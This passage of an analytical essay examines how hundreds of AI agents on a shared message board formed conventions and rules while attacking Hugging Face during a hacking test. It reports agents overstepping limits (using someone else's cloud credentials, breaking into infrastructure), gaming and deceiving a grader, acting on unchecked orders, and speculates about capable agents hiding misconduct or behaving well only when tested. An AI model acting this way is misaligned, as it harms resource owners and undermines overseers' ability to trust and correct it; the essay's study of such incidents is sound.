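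Controlled experiments have produced the same kind of convergence. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game in pairs. Each player picked a name from a list, scored if its partner picked the same one, and remembered only its own recent rounds. Whole populations settled on a shared name although no one had imposed it.

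A convention like this needs no authority to enforce it. Once most players use a name, using any other loses points, so an agent that only maximises its score will conform. The same is true of inboxes, because a message left where nobody looks is useless.

Other, more demanding rules on the board let an agent declare itself the owner of a shared resource, post HOLD to ask others not to touch something, or post VETO to stop a proposed action. Obeying these rules sometimes required an agent to give up something it wanted, so obedience to them is better evidence that the agent saw itself as a participant.

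One team of agents had agreed that only one of them could write to a shared store. A file the team needed disappeared from the store, and the agent responsible for it stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy only when nobody objected. The agent responsible for the file later returned and thanked it. Another agent noticed that many others were violating a HOLD and decided to keep obeying it. This comes close to what Hart called the internal point of view, because the agent treated the rule as a standard for its own conduct and saw the others as breaking it.

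A third agent obtained credentials for somebody else's cloud computing service. It checked whether the board had posted a HOLD, found none, and noted that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to see what the credentials gave access to, treating the board's permission as sufficient even though the service belonged to someone else.

The system also worked badly at times. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. After some cases of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

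The agents developed roles as well as rules. PHASEONE10841 was running out of computing budget for its task, so it gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a far larger budget. The investigators replaced part of the newcomer's name and call it PHASEONE[big]. It divided the work into projects and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. It was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and agents that received its assignments often delegated parts of them to others. Some agents became recruiters and looked for volunteers willing to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help everyone else.

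### Did the board have authority?

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the order the agents created came to bind them. He calls this self-transcendence, a term he takes from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Individuals produce a social order through their dealings with one another, and that order then constrains each of them as if from outside. A queue, for example, consists only of the people standing in it, yet each person who joins finds it already there and has to wait.

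Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", the social entity that formed through its use. Nobody designed the Board. It outlasted individual agents, had different roles, and gave its members reasons to act. He finds no founding agreement in the record, but expects people to invent one when they retell the story, just as an ancient Jewish text describes the fallen angels binding themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon.

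His best example is an agent called KAM1196A. It had promised to take down its own target program in an experiment, which would almost certainly make it fail its task. It wrote "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it that the result would help hundreds of others and asked it to honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it ended with "We'll honor". METR could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

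Grinbaum treats the agents' written reasoning as a record of the reasons they gave, which may differ from what caused their behaviour. The agents learned words such as "veto" and "commitment" from human writing and were reorganising what they had learned. He grants that the quoted exchanges may not be representative, since AI systems helped to select them. He uses "authority" to mean only that agents treated the Board's instructions as reasons, which does not make the Board legitimate or a person.

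A simpler explanation is that the agents wanted to pass their test and found other agents useful. The experiments that look like self-sacrifice are less of a problem for this explanation than they seem. Many of the volunteers believed themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen the flag by an illegitimate route and that the imagined grader would fail them for it. Let $q$ be an agent's chance of passing if it refuses to volunteer, $n$ the number of other agents its experiment would help, $d$ the amount it would add to each one's chance of passing, and $w$ the weight it gives to another agent's success compared with its own. If volunteering means certain failure, it is worthwhile when

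$$w\,n\,d > q, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > \frac{q}{n\,d}.$$

Suppose the experiment would raise the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each. An agent that gives itself a 2 percent chance of passing should volunteer if it values another agent's success at least 1/150 as much as its own. With a 50 percent chance, the threshold rises to one-sixth. Agents reasoned in roughly this way. One that had a large budget but thought itself poisoned agreed to an experiment because its "own utility" might already be near zero. The agent that first proposed a script to report on the grader's behaviour prepared one for its own submission, then deleted it because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

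But an agent that purely pursued its task wouldn't have even a small positive $w$. Some agents left behind scripts that could help only others, because the agents that wrote them would have stopped running before any results came in. METR also noticed no agents trying to use others' work without contributing any of their own, which is the obvious strategy for an agent that cares only about its own score.

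A third explanation is the models' training. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It found that some had occasionally learned during training to use improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing the main model in the incident as trained to advance persistence and collaboration between agents. A model trained this way may treat an assignment on a message board like one from a legitimate teammate.

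This account is compatible with Grinbaum's loop, which requires only that rules arise among the agents and then guide them. It weakens the stronger claim that the agents deferred to the board because it was their own society, because they may have deferred to anything that looked like a team. Task pursuit explains why they attacked Hugging Face, and trained cooperation explains much of how they treated one another. The agent that kept to a HOLD while others broke it is harder to explain by the pursuit of a score alone, but it is only one case, and obeying a HOLD may also have been a trained habit.

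In either case, the agents overrode an outside institution while deferring to one of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted this pattern when they argued that AIs might respect one another's property but not that of humans. The incident only partly supports their prediction. The agents on the board were mostly copies of one model with the same goal, so their rules never had to settle a serious conflict of aims. Hugging Face had something the agents were trying to get, but it was not represented on the board. Nobody tested whether the agents would have respected a HOLD posted by a human who took part in the discussion.

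### Training an agent to take part

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the conduct that people later objected to. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack, this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. A company can therefore unintentionally teach an agent to treat rules as obstacles by rewarding results without noticing how the agent got them.

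In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid damaging the structures in society that support good public discussion, decision-making and self-government. One of its concerns is the illegitimate seizure of power. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, who could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures.

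Someone who refuses an illegitimate order on these grounds acts as a participant. But Anthropic asks for this attitude and trains Claude to have it, rather than relying on Claude to infer it from recognising that it is part of society. Nobody has shown that agents with better self-models respect institutions more, as they should if participation followed from self-knowledge. If it comes from training, it remains to be shown how reliably training produces it and whether it survives when a rule gets in the way of a task.

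An Anthropic model took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK test, which shows that publishing an aim does not guarantee the behaviour. But the test did not compare models trained with and without the constitution, so it is a poor measure of the constitution's effect.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions it is given at the time of use. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that the same model may act as a participant in outside institutions or as an intruder, depending on its instructions and software.

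### Why more capable agents might behave differently

The numbers in these incidents make the evidence look broader than it is. The 700 attackers were copies of two models that read the same board and influenced one another, so they are far from 700 independent observations. They were also a selected group, since they came from tens of thousands of agents taking a hacking test, and most of those on the board had tasks that no model had ever solved. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

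Greater capability could remove some of this misconduct. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to get past a grader that did not exist. A better-informed agent would have submitted the flag it had already calculated and left Hugging Face alone, though it would still have cheated on its test.

More capable agents could also be better at hiding misconduct. The OpenAI agents worked hard to deceive an automated grader but rarely tried to hide from people, perhaps because people seldom affected whether they passed. An agent that expected human investigators could put the same effort into deceiving them. Good behaviour in a test would then be weak evidence that an agent respects rules, since an agent that recognised the test would have a reason to behave well either way.

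The incentives would also change. These agents worked for hours or days towards a single score and owned nothing they could lose. Their conduct is therefore a poor guide to how the agents in the bargaining arguments would behave, since those agents hold property and expect to keep trading.
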